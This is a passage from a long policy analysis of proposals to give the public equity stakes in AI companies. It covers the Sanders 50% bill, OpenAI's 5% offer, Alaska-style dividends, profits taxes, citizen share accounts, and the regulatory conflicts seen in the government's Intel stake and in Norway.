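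If AI draws on the knowledge of all humanity, the companies owe all humanity, but the bill would pay only Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population. Split among everyone in the world, $350 billion would come to about $43 a year each. Bearer-Friend and Polcz see it as an advantage that the tax would also dilute foreign shareholders. Foreigners would therefore supply much of the knowledge and bear some of the cost but receive nothing. Congress may be the only body able to collect this money, but that does not entitle Americans to all of it.

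The fourth step requires a reason for the public to own shares, because a government could collect the public's portion through ordinary taxes. Bearer-Friend and Polcz offer several reasons. A young technology company can lose money for years and owe no income tax while its founders' shares make them rich. A tax paid in shares reaches that wealth immediately and takes no cash from the company. It also gives the public a vote and access to inside information. These are decent reasons for taking some shares, but they do not explain why the public should take half. Bearer-Friend and Polcz call the rate largely a political question.

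Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* argues that technology executives can hardly complain that partial nationalisation is unfair if they are right that AI will destroy a huge number of jobs. The argument would apply even to a model trained entirely on licensed data, but it depends on the jobs disappearing. The Congressional Research Service found no evidence of widespread disruption to jobs from AI as of July 2026.

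### Political control of the fund

Even if the public deserves the shares, politicians would choose who votes them. The economist Dean Baker, whom Bruenig quotes, accuses Donald Trump of using the government to enrich his family and suppress criticism, and asks why any progressive would want to give him more power.

Bruenig replies that presidents do not need shares to pressure companies. Baker's own example involved the broadcaster CBS, in which the government had no stake, and Trump took Fable offline although the government had no stake in Anthropic either. Trump has done little with the companies the government owns, such as Amtrak and the Postal Service. At the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, he stopped managers from outsourcing some IT jobs. His administration has also acquired stakes in 29 companies, worth about $27 billion. In Bruenig's view, its most significant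 use of these stakes was to keep the U.S. Steel plant in Illinois open.

Bruenig is right that private ownership is weak protection against a determined president. But the post office is a poor guide to what a president would do with AI companies, because it offers much less to someone who wants power. In June, the government could only stop Anthropic from offering its models. With a board majority, it could replace the chief executive, drop the company's rules against surveillance work, or change how its models answer questions about an election.

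Bruenig sees this finer control as a reason for public ownership, because AI moves faster than Congress can write laws. The bill would require the commission to publish its votes every quarter, which is much more open than the secret framework for testing new models. But the commission would report on its actions in the boardroom only once a year, and could leave out confidential company information.

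### One shareholder in every competitor

Owning half of every large AI company would give the fund a financial reason to oppose competition among them. Suppose OpenAI cuts its prices and wins customers from Anthropic, raising its own yearly profit by $10 million and lowering Anthropic's by $14 million. The fund and OpenAI's private shareholders each own half of OpenAI, so each gains $5 million. But the fund also loses $7 million on its Anthropic shares, leaving it $2 million worse off. If the fund's managers considered only money, they would want OpenAI to keep its prices up.

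US antitrust law already bars one person from being a director of two competing companies. The Sanders bill would forbid the commission to vote in ways that coordinate competitors. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when all the fund's directors have the same goals. The danger of coordination is smaller than with an ordinary investor, because one of those goals is fair competition and none of them is profit. But politicians who wanted to send voters bigger cheques would have a reason to push for profit over fair competition.

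The ban might also prevent a common owner from getting every company to delay a dangerous kind of model at the same time. Delaying a product is a competitive decision, and the bill forbids even votes that have "the effect of coordinating" such decisions. A joint delay would be the most useful thing a common owner could do, because no company would lose customers by being careful.

### Investment after the tax

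Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that their tax would reduce investment in AI, but think the expected profits are large enough to withstand it. Each company would pay their tax only once, however. The bill's tax on later share issues would discourage investment much more.

Suppose a company already half-owned by the fund sells shares to raise an amount C for a project that adds Y to the company's value. It has to give the fund as many shares as it sells, so the fund still owns half of everything and gains Y/2. The new investors need shares worth C, the amount they paid. That leaves the existing private shareholders with a gain of

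Y/2 − C

which is positive only if Y is more than 2C. A $10 billion data centre would have to add more than $20 billion to the company's value before they gained anything from it. If this rule had applied when Anthropic raised more than $117 billion in November, over $58 billion would have moved from its existing private shareholders to the fund.

Borrowing the money would avoid the problem, because the fund would then bear half the cost of repayment. The private shareholders would gain (Y − C)/2, which is positive whenever the project is worth more than it costs. The bill would therefore push AI companies into debt and make them more likely to go bankrupt. It would also discourage them from paying staff in shares. A $1 million bonus would cost the private shareholders $1 million if the company paid it in new shares, but only $500,000 if it paid in cash.

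Start-ups would suffer most, because they have little cash and cannot easily borrow. A start-up with $199 million in AI sales would owe nothing, but at $201 million it would have to give the government a half share. Investors in a new rival to OpenAI would expect to lose half their gains if it succeeded. Congress could prevent much of the damage to later fundraising by exempting shares that companies sell for cash at the market price, but then the public's stake would gradually shrink.

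### Tax or confiscation

AI companies would almost certainly sue, making the argument published in The Volokh Conspiracy that the tax takes property without compensation. Bearer-Friend and Polcz answer that the government never has to compensate people for taxes, and that taxes don't have to be paid in money. In 1929 the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland tax paid in oyster shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds. They add that issuing new shares dilutes existing shares but does not confiscate them.

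They also identify the weakest point in their case. Under one legal test, a demand for interchangeable goods, such as oyster shells, is a tax, while a demand for a specific asset is a taking that requires compensation. Ordinary shares on a stock exchange might count as interchangeable, though no court has decided this. A copy of the Anthropic share that elects most of the board probably would not, because nothing like it is for sale.

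Non-voting shares would be easier to defend as a tax, but they would not give the public the say over AI that Sanders wants. If Congress insisted on voting shares and lost in court, the government would have to return them or pay for them, which would cost $7 trillion by Sanders's estimate.

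## A small public stake, citizen accounts and taxes

OpenAI and some members of the Trump administration favour a much smaller public stake than Sanders does. It would give Americans part of the returns from AI and leave control with the companies.

### From Altman's essay to OpenAI's offer

Sam Altman set out an early version of the idea in "Moore's Law for Everything", a 2021 essay. He expected AI to take over much of the paid work that people now do, so that wealth would flow to whoever owned companies and land. He proposed taxing both to finance an American Equity Fund. Large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. The fund would give every adult money and shares each year, and Altman estimated that this annual payment would be worth about $13,500 per person within a decade.

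If a company paid such a tax in new shares every year for ten years, its original shareholders would own about 78% of the company (0.975¹⁰).

OpenAI returned to the subject in April 2026 with *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of proposals it called "intentionally early and exploratory", which included a Public Wealth Fund. According to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would cover every citizen, including people with no investments. The Decoder reported that, in addition to the fund, the document recommended higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings.

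President Trump took up the idea in early June, days after Sanders announced his plan for a 50% stake. Altman had been promoting a public stake to the administration for about a year, according to Axios' *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"*, and people in the industry had talked about stakes of 1% to 5%. Trump said "the public will become very rich" if the companies gave something back, as Fortune (2026) reported.

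Trump's advisers disagreed about who should hold the shares. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted to put them in Trump Accounts, a new kind of investment account for children, while Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, according to Mueller (2026), in *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*. Altman had originally suggested a mixture of the two. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about any stake, and the Republican senator Cynthia Lummis called the proposal a "head-scratcher".

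On July 2 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the government 5% of the company. OpenAI would donate the shares to a public fund, and other leading American AI companies would do the same, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* described the talks as very preliminary. A deal would probably need an act of Congress. When CNBC asked Trump about the offer that day, he talked instead about the government's shares in the chipmaker Intel, according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *Joe Kernen Interviews President Trump for CNBC in the Oval Office* (2026).

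Anthropic has not offered a stake. An unnamed source told Reuters that the company and the administration had never discussed one, and Anthropic declined to comment. Its published position, in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, depends on how many people lose their jobs:

- At about 5% unemployment, the government would let more people have investment accounts like the Trump Accounts, and let the accounts hold more kinds of asset, which could include shares in AI companies.
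- At 10%, the priority would be more generous unemployment insurance.
- At unprecedented levels, the country would need new taxes and new ways to share the money, possibly including a basic income, a sovereign wealth fund or "equity-sharing mechanisms".

Anthropic says it is willing to help fund these measures. But it places national shared ownership of AI companies under the last and least certain case it considers, whereas OpenAI would start it now.

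By early December 2026, neither company had announced a deal with the government. Trump's latest substantive public comment was in a TIME interview published on October 1. He ruled out nationalising the AI companies and, when asked about taking shares, said, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

Some of OpenAI's own investors told Axios that the offer looked like a public relations stunt, or a way to win favour with an administration that was deciding when OpenAI could release its models. The Next Web describes it as a hedge against something larger, such as the Sanders bill. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and trouble making a profit. These motives are plausible, but they would matter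 less if the stake were large enough to change people's lives.

### About $6 a year

Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, so a 5% stake would be worth $42.6 billion. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, it would distribute $2.13 billion, or about $6 for each of 340 million Americans.

A bigger programme would pay more:

| Public stake | Value of the stake | 5% payout per year | Per American |
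| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% of OpenAI, at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 |
| 5% of Anthropic, at $1.5 trillion | $75 billion | $3.8 billion | $11 |
| 5% of every company under the Sanders bill, at $14 trillion | $700 billion | $35 billion | $103 |
| 50% of the same companies | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,030 |

The $103 figure relies on the valuation from Sanders's office, which is probably too high. A 5% stake would pay each American about $15 a year on Bruenig's narrower estimate, which counts only Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini.

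Supporters of small stakes point out that the companies may grow. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that even 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. That would be a large gift to the government, but it would pay each American only about $9 a year. OpenAI would have to be worth about $136 trillion, more than four times the yearly output of the American economy, for the stake in it alone to pay each American $1,000 a year.

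As with the Sanders fund, the cash would probably have to come from selling shares. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Mueller that he expected no normal dividends "for a very long time". If shares were sold to fund the payments, the payments would shrink unless the share price rose by about 5% a year.

The government could divide the same $2.13 billion a year among fewer people, such as by paying about $21,000 each to 100,000 people who had lost their jobs to AI. But it is difficult to determine whether AI caused a job loss, and most citizens would get nothing from a fund that politicians had described as theirs.

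### How Alaska pays its dividend

OpenAI's executives suggested modelling the fund on the Alaska Permanent Fund, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). Alaska owns the land under its largest oil field, and companies that pump oil there pay the state a royalty, typically an eighth of the oil's value. Since 1976 the state constitution has required Alaska to put at least a quarter of its mineral royalties into the Permanent Fund.

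A state corporation invests the money around the world in shares, bonds, property and private companies. The fund held about $80 billion in 2025, and most of its growth now comes from investments rather than new oil money. Alaska cannot spend the original deposits without changing its constitution, but the legislature can spend their earnings. State law limits annual withdrawals to about 5% of the fund's average value over several years, which reduces the effect of one bad year on the stock market on the state budget.

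The legislature divides each withdrawal between public services and the dividend. Almost everyone who has lived in Alaska for a full calendar year, including children, can claim the dividend. It was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, and politics explains much of the difference. An old law sets a formula for the payment, but the state has paid less than the formula requires every year since 2016. Alaska's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the dividend needs the legislature's approval each year, like any other spending.

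Alaska's fund holds more than $100,000 for each resident, while the 5% OpenAI has offered would be worth $125 for each American.

### Whether the dividend stops people working

A common worry about paying everyone is that some people will stop working. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu tested this in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), using Alaska's dividend, which was first paid in 1982. Alaska cannot be compared directly with its neighbours because its oil economy is unusual, so they compared it with a weighted mixture of other states whose employment had closely followed Alaska's before the dividend. They then measured how far Alaska diverged from this mixture afterwards.

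Jones and Marinescu found that Alaska's dividend had no effect on the share of people with jobs. Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, an increase of about 17%. Some people may have cut their hours, and others may have taken part-time jobs they would not otherwise have had. Jones and Marinescu think Alaskans created local work by spending the dividend, which made up for anyone who left a job. Consistent with this explanation, employment held up better in businesses that serve local customers, such as shops, than in those that sell elsewhere.

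Mouhcine Guettabi and two other economists later studied how the payment affects work, using the fact that it arrives once a year and varies in size. They found that people worked slightly shorter hours in the months after a larger dividend, mainly among women, and saw signs that employers wanted more workers.

So the dividend doesn't seem to have hurt employment much. But $1,000 or $2,000 a year is too little to live on, and the result is weak evidence of what a payment large enough to replace a wage would do. It also comes from a single state where most people could find work if they wanted it. If AI had eliminated many jobs, discouraging people from work would be a smaller concern.

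### Oil royalties and donated shares

A royalty brings in cash whenever a company pumps oil, even if the company is losing money overall. Donated shares bring in no cash until the company pays a dividend or the fund sells them. Alaska also receives new royalties every year for as long as the oil flows, whereas OpenAI has described a single gift, which would be diluted when the company later issued new shares.

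Alaska also invests its oil royalties in other assets. If the price of oil collapsed, the state would lose royalties, but the fund would still own shares in thousands of companies. A fund made up of OpenAI shares would depend on OpenAI's performance. It could gradually sell them and buy a broad index fund, which would be closer to Alaska's approach.

It may still be reasonable to keep the AI shares, because they would pay out most when people most needed the money. If AI takes people's jobs, AI companies will probably be very profitable. A broad index would give some of the same protection, because other companies would also profit from replacing staff with AI. The index would do better than the AI shares if the gains went mainly to companies that use AI rather than those that build it, which could well happen if competition keeps AI prices low.

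Finally, Alaska owned its oil and so could refuse to let companies take it. Companies do not need similar permission from the federal government to train a model, so the fund would depend on their generosity or on a new law.

### Taxing profits instead

Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser, wrote "JUST. TAX. THEM." when he heard about OpenAI's offer, as Axios reported.

A profits tax is similar to a non-voting share, since both give the government a claim to part of a company's profits but no vote. Suppose an AI company makes a profit of $100. The federal corporate tax rate is 21%, so the government takes $21 and the shareholders have a claim to the other $79. If the government also holds 5% of the shares, without voting rights, it has a claim to another $3.95, for a total of $24.95. It could collect the same amount by raising the tax rate to about 25%.

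On this view, the American public already has something like a 21% non-voting share in every profitable AI company, and OpenAI's offer would add about four points. The tax and the share differ in several ways, though:

- **Timing.** A company owes tax on this year's profit even if it reinvests every dollar. A shareholder may wait years for a dividend.
- **Losses.** A company that is losing money, such as OpenAI, owes little or no profits tax, but a government that held its shares could still sell them.
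- **Avoidance.** Companies use deductions and foreign subsidiaries to reduce their taxable profits. A shareholder benefits from money the company saves this way, because it belongs to all the shareholders.
- **Risk.** If OpenAI went bankrupt, the shares would be worthless. The tax would still bring in money from whichever companies replaced it.

Taxes also work without the companies' consent. Congress could raise the corporate rate, and nobody would have a serious argument that it owed compensation. A higher rate for AI companies alone would be harder to design, because Congress would have to decide how much of Google's profit comes from AI. The Sanders bill has the same difficulty in separating Gemini from the rest of Google. Raising the rate for all companies avoids this problem and also taxes banks and retailers that profit by replacing staff with AI.

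Other taxes are less like owning a share of a company. Some people have suggested a charge on every token an AI model processes. A company would owe this even while losing money, and would probably pass much of it on to customers, including schools and hospitals. In 2017, Bill Gates proposed taxing robots as human workers are taxed, partly to slow automation. If a tax discourages AI, it raises less money for sharing AI's gains.

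Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has leaned towards taxation. Fortune reported that he thinks the government could fund a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax if AI permanently reduces the need for workers.

### Giving citizens their own shares

Under universal basic capital, each citizen holds shares directly rather than through a state fund. The closest US equivalent is the Trump Account, which Congress created in 2025. Any American citizen under 18 can have one, and the government puts $1,000 into the accounts of children born from 2025 to 2028, according to Accounting Today's *Trump rings Wall Street opening bell, hails Trump accounts* (2026). Families can also contribute. The accounts normally hold index funds of American companies, and children generally cannot withdraw money before the year they turn 18.

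Trump Accounts held more than $9 billion by December 1 (The White House, *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion*, 2026). Business leaders have begun adding shares in their own companies, which the Treasury now allows if the gift goes through a charity. Gwynne Shotwell, the president of SpaceX, pledged 2 million SpaceX shares worth $300 million (Lake, *Gwynne Shotwell’s $300 million SpaceX pledge to Trump Accounts*, 2026). SpaceX and Elon Musk then promised two shares to every active account (Revell, *Trump Accounts explained*, 2026). At the price implied by Shotwell's pledge, two shares would be worth about $300. Because SpaceX owns xAI, the children who hold these accounts will own a very small stake in a frontier AI developer.

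On November 20, Bessent said that an Anthropic founder would soon make a large gift to the accounts (Reuters' *Anthropic founder to make large gift to Trump accounts, Bessent says* (2026)). He did not name the founder or the amount (EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation* (2026)). This would be a personal gift, not a public stake granted by Anthropic.

If OpenAI put its 5% into the accounts, as Bessent's plan would allow, each of roughly 73 million American children would get about $580. At 7% annual growth, a newborn's share would be worth almost $2,000 at 18. This would not help a 45-year-old translator who loses her job next year. Anthropic's proposal to open such accounts to more people would help workers like her, and Axios reports that Anthropic would give priority to people whose jobs AI threatens.

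Owning shares through an index fund gives people returns but little control. The company that manages the fund usually votes the shares, so a child with a Trump Account has no say over what OpenAI or SpaceX builds. Citizens who held voting shares directly could vote them, but millions of people with a few shares each would find it hard to organise.

### Relocation, politics and the temptation to sell

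The sums above assume that the payments continue. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), an article for Epoch AI, compares ways of sharing wealth in a future where machines do most of the work. It sets aside how the government raises the money and focuses on who controls the capital, meaning the companies and machines that produce income. It ranks basic income lowest on control, a sovereign wealth fund higher, and universal basic capital higher still.

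Basic income relies on the government's power to tax. If an AI company moves its headquarters or its profits abroad, the government may collect less. A state fund or citizen that owns shares keeps the same claim wherever the company goes, but a new host country could tax the dividends or seize the company.

Even if the company stays where it is, a government that no longer needs its citizens' work might stop paying them. Trammell and Ho describe a worry that people will lose their bargaining power along with their jobs. Workers won the vote and the welfare state partly because factories needed them and they could strike. Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too pessimistic, since rich countries already support pensioners and disabled people whose work the economy values little. But these people live among millions of taxpayers who can still strike and who expect to be old one day.

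A state fund is only partly protected from politics. Alaska's constitution has stopped politicians from spending its fund's original deposits, but they have repeatedly cut the dividend. Shares in citizens' own names should be safer because they would be private property, protected by the same Fifth Amendment that makes it so hard for Sanders to take shares from the companies' owners. A future government could still tax citizens' shares heavily.

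| | Profits tax and basic income | State fund | Shares held by citizens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The company moves abroad | Revenue may fall | The fund keeps its claim | Citizens keep their claim |
| A new government dislikes the payments | It can repeal them | It can cut the payout or spend the fund | It has to tax or take private property |
| A poor person needs cash now | The law can stop people selling future payments | Individuals cannot sell the fund's shares | The person can sell, unless the law forbids it |
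| Who can vote the shares | Nobody, as there are none | Officials | Citizens or their fund managers, if the shares carry votes |

The main weakness of universal basic capital is that people can sell their shares. Someone facing eviction will sensibly sell, and after enough bad years the rich would own most of the shares again. Trammell and Ho note that the government could restrict sales, just as it already forbids Americans to borrow against their future Social Security pensions. In his 2021 essay, Altman likewise proposed barring people from selling or borrowing against future payments from the equity fund.

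In 1971 Congress settled Alaska Natives' land claims partly by giving them shares in new Native-owned corporations, and barred them from selling the shares for 20 years. Before the ban ran out, Congress extended it for each corporation unless its shareholders voted to lift it, so the shares stayed in Native ownership. But children born after the settlement received shares only if they inherited them or their corporation chose to issue more. A one-off gift of AI shares to today's citizens would leave out later generations in the same way.

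If people are banned from selling their stake, they can't use it when they are desperate. Trammell and Ho therefore ask why the state should not hand out cash and let those who want shares buy them. They offer three possible reasons. People may save too little because they are used to earning a living. Spreading ownership may protect everyone from a few very powerful owners. And a large fund can invest in private companies, and use its votes, more cheaply than millions of individuals can.

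The second reason supports voting shares more than non-voting or index-fund shares. Trammell and Ho imagine an extreme version in which each citizen gets a "kill switch" for some piece of valuable equipment and could stop the machines as workers once stopped factories. They accept that this could be extremely dangerous. By comparison, a 5% non-voting stake would offer little protection, because its holders could not stop anything.

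### How much AI would have to earn

A payment that replaced people's wages would have to be thousands of times larger than the $6 a year that OpenAI's stake might pay. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2025) estimates how productive AI would have to be to fund $12,000 a year for every American adult, which would cost about 11% of GDP. A fund paying out 5% a year would need about $64 trillion to make those payments, nine times what Sanders's office expects.

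Nayebi's model divides the economy into tasks. Machines can do 42% of them and people do the rest. AI makes machines γ times more productive at their tasks than automation was before AI, and no new tasks appear. The two kinds of task are poor substitutes for each other. For example, a hospital with excellent diagnostic software still needs nurses. Human work therefore remains valuable and limits how much of the economy's income goes to machines.

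The government receives

Θ × (1 − c) × the income from automation

where c is the share of that income that goes on running costs, safety and compliance, and Θ, the rate of public capture, is the share of the remainder that the public gets through taxes, shares or anything else. Nayebi sets c at 60%, based on estimates of OpenAI's costs, and Θ at 14.5%, the average rate of federal tax that US companies actually pay on their profits.

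With these figures, AI would have to make automation 5.6 times as productive as it was before. If the public captured a third of the income, 3.2 times would be enough. Nayebi gives wide ranges, of 4.8 to 7.6 for the first figure as running costs vary, and 2.4 to 4.4 for the second when the difficulty of substitution varies too. In general, the required productivity is

γ = 5.6 × (0.145/Θ)^0.66

The exponent is less than 1, so each extra point of capture helps less than the one before. Nayebi concludes that moderate public claims achieve much of what nationalisation would.

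The figure of 5.6 is hard to accept, however. The public would receive 14.5% of the 40% left after costs, or 5.8% of the income from automation. Even if automation earned the whole of GDP, the public would receive only 5.8% of GDP, about half of the 11% that the payment costs. At today's rate of capture and Nayebi's costs, automation would have to earn 190% of GDP (11% divided by 5.8%) to fund the payment, which is impossible however much AI improves.

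The same calculation gives Θ for public stakes of different sizes. A 5% stake applies to what remains after tax, so it raises Θ from 14.5% to about 18.8%. The table assumes that the public has the stake in every company that profits from automation and receives its full share of the profits each year.

| Public stake, on top of current tax | Public capture | Required productivity, by Nayebi's formula | Income needed from automation, as a share of GDP |
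| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.5% | 5.6 times | 190% (impossible) |
| 5% | 18.8% | 4.7 times | 146% (impossible) |
| 22% | 33% | 3.2 times | 83% |
| 50% | 57% | 2.3 times | 48% |
| 100% | 100% | 1.6 times | 28% |

Nayebi's argument for raising public capture is therefore stronger than the paper suggests, and the case for stopping at a third is weaker. If the public captured a third, income from automation would still have to reach 83% of GDP, leaving little for people whose work machines could not do. The result depends heavily on costs. If costs fell from 60% to 30% of the income from automation, a third would be enough once that income reached 48% of GDP.

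The model probably underestimates what the public already collects, because it leaves out state taxes and shareholders' taxes on dividends and capital gains. The payment it models is also very expensive. To fund a payment costing 5% of GDP, or about $5,500 per adult, automation would have to earn 38% of GDP at one-third capture.

Nayebi finds that a few powerful AI companies would make larger profits, which a government could share out, and that new competitors would shrink those profits. The price cuts of autumn 2026 left the companies with less profit for the public to claim, but users gained immediately from cheaper AI, without any fund or tax. Someone who has lost a job gets little from cheaper AI, though, and would still need an income.

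## When the regulator is also a shareholder

A government that owns part of an AI company profits when the company's shares rise. It also decides how strictly to test the company's models, which AI suppliers government departments use, and whether to rescue the company if it runs out of money. The government can therefore make its shares more valuable by using those powers in the company's favour.

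A government that owns shares in a company it regulates might become less willing to enforce its rules, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge warned, according to the energy news site Latitude Media. *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, adds that a procurement office might buy from the company the state partly owns, making it harder for newer companies to compete.

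### What a safety delay costs the government

Suppose regulators can make a company hold back a new model for six months of safety tests. The delay lowers the company's value by $20 billion, but its customers switch to rivals, whose combined value rises by $16 billion. Shareholders across the industry lose $4 billion in total. If the tests prevent $6 billion of expected harm to the public, and customers barely notice the wait, the delay is worth ordering.

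Suppose blocking a model's release would reduce the company's value by $20 billion. A government that holds 5% of the company would lose $1 billion on its shares, much less than the harm avoided. A government that holds 50% would lose $10 billion, which is more than the harm avoided, so it would allow the release if it treats its own money like any other public benefit.

Taxes already give every government a weaker version of this incentive. Because the Treasury collects $21 for every $79 left to shareholders, it loses about $1.1 billion when the industry's shareholders lose $4 billion. The delayed company's tax bill falls by more than that, but its rivals' bills rise, and it makes no difference to the Treasury which company pays.

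| What the government holds | Lost tax | Loss on shares | Harm avoided, minus both losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No shares | $1.1 billion | None | $4.9 billion |
| 5% of the company | $1.1 billion | $1 billion | $3.9 billion |
| 50% of the company | $1.1 billion | $10 billion | −$5.1 billion |
| 50% of every company in the industry | $1.1 billion | $2 billion | $2.9 billion |

The 5% stake looks harmless in the table because the table assumes the government counts all of the harm. In practice, an accident might never happen, or might happen under a different president, whereas the share price falls immediately. If officials count only a quarter of the harm, or $1.5 billion, it still outweighs the lost tax but not the lost tax plus a $1 billion loss on the shares, so even a small stake could change a close decision.

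The officials who test models receive none of this money. The incentive probably works mainly through politicians, who can take credit for a rising share price and may have promised voters a yearly payment that depends on it.

### How the government got its Intel shares

The chipmaker Intel is the best recent American test. The Biden administration awarded it almost $8 billion under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories in the United States. In August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to release the unpaid grants in return for shares. Intel (2025) announced that the government would get 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, at $20.47 each. The total price was about $8.9 billion, including $3.2 billion from a separate programme to make chips for the military. Trump valued the shares at about $11 billion, which implies a discount of about a fifth.

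The government holds ordinary voting shares, although the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told CNBC days earlier that they would be non-voting, Fortune (2025) reported. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice that US companies file after major events, the government must vote as Intel's board recommends. It can vote freely only on a few matters, such as a proposal that would break the agreement or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government. The deal therefore strengthened Intel's directors against its other shareholders.

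The government also received warrants that let it buy up to 240.5 million new shares at $20 each if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. At early November's share price, selling the foundry would have given the government a profit of almost $9 billion at the other shareholders' expense. The warrants therefore discourage a sale without giving the government a formal veto.

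In exchange, the government released Intel from most of the conditions on its grants. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) on the closing of the deal lists the dropped conditions, including construction milestones, workforce rules and a duty to share unusually high cash flow from the subsidised projects. Limits on expanding in certain foreign countries stayed. In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the government had given up enforceable promises for a risky investment. She had earlier co-sponsored an amendment requiring the government to take equity or something similar in return for chip subsidies, so she was objecting to the terms of the deal rather than to government ownership itself.

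The dropped conditions are the clearest example of the government relaxing rules for Intel, but it dropped them to get the shares, so they do not show that owning shares made it lenient. They suggest a different danger, that a company could offer the public a stake to escape regulation. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, suspect that this is why AI billionaires are open to public shareholdings. They think the billionaires expect to gain more from favourable policies than they give up in shares.

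Intel did not volunteer for the deal, however. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents in which a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, warned the company against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The board's minutes describe the proposed terms as unattractive, but the directors approved the deal two days later. A shareholder, Richard Paisner, is suing the board and the department over what he calls extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won the immediate release of the grants. A hearing is due on December 10.

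### What officials have done for Intel since

Shapiro had also told Intel to consider the value of the administration's support in dealing with customers. That support appears to have been substantial. A Bloomberg column in the Taipei Times (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Lutnick personally pushed deals for Intel with Nvidia, SpaceX and Apple. In June 2026 Trump announced on social media a chipmaking deal between Apple and Intel. *Intel, Apple were in talks for months about chip deal* (Goswami, 2026) reports that the post surprised Intel's executives and sent Intel's shares up 9%.

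MacRumors' *Apple Agreed to Intel Chips Amid White House Tariff Talks* (2026) describes another Wall Street Journal report, which says that Trump and Lutnick urged Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, to use Intel's factories. According to the report, Cook was lobbying against a 100% tariff on imported chips at the time, which gave Apple a reason to listen. The meetings took place in August 2025, the month of the Intel deal, so officials may have been promoting Intel before the government owned any shares in it.

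When the government took its stake, Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute had raised the possibility that technology companies would buy inferior Intel chips to please Trump (Fortune, 2025). But Apple also had a commercial reason to look at Intel. Demand for AI chips had left Apple's usual manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, with little spare capacity. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, quoted in the Taipei Times column, expected TSMC to keep more than 90% of Apple's supply.

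In July 2026 Trump boasted to CNBC about the government's Intel stake, saying, "I think we made 60 or $70 billion in eight months." *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) values the shares at about $61 billion on June 22, when Intel's price peaked, which would have been a gain of about $52 billion. By November 6 they were worth about $24 billion, still 2.75 times what the government had paid. Other chip companies' shares rose and fell too, so official favours cannot explain all of the movement.

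The Intel case is therefore fairly good evidence of favouritism but weak evidence of lax regulation. Officials pushed customers towards Intel, but there is no comparable evidence that they ignored a breach of the rules. Intel also faces no equivalent of the government's tests of AI models for hacking ability, so a decision like the safety delay in the example has not come up.

An AI company would value the same sort of help. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Sebastian Mallaby suggests that OpenAI offered the government 5% partly to reassure investors. If the government acts as a company's chief salesperson, investors can expect the company to survive. The American Action Forum's *AI* predicts that businesses choosing an AI tool would start to consider suppliers' White House connections as well as their price and quality.

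### What Norway can show

Both sides of the argument cite Norway because its government owns a great deal and, by most standards, regulates well. Sanders and Schneier write that Norway's sovereign wealth fund has large stakes in oil companies but does not seem to have made them greener, and that the country's dependence on those companies has held back its climate policy. Their argument conflates the fund, which is diversified, with the state's separate 67% stake in Equinor.

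Norway's sovereign wealth fund is a poor test of whether ownership corrupts regulation. It invests only outside Norway and usually owns no more than a few per cent of a company. Norway does not decide where ExxonMobil may drill in Texas, so it cannot relax the rules there to raise the value of its shares. Such small holdings also give the fund little power to make an oil company greener.

Equinor is a better test, because Norway regulates its drilling at home. But Norway also taxes offshore oil profits at 78%. Of every $100 in profit that Equinor makes there, the state takes $78 in tax and, through its shares, has a claim to about $15 of the remaining $22. If the state sold its shares, it would still have a strong reason to keep oil production going. Norway's reluctance to stop drilling therefore shows that governments protect an important source of income, but it is little evidence of how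 owning shares affects regulation.

Governments have a mixed record of regulating companies they own shares in. Norway has taxed carbon emissions from its offshore oil industry since 1991, even though its own oil company has to pay the tax, but the government has also continued to license new exploration.

Sanders and Schneier would tax AI instead of taking shares, for instance with a token tax or a charge on data centres' energy use. The Norwegian case suggests that this would not remove the conflict. A government that relied on a token tax would lose money whenever a safety rule reduced the use of AI. But it would have no reason to favour one company over another, which is an advantage over owning part of OpenAI.

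### State-owned companies elsewhere

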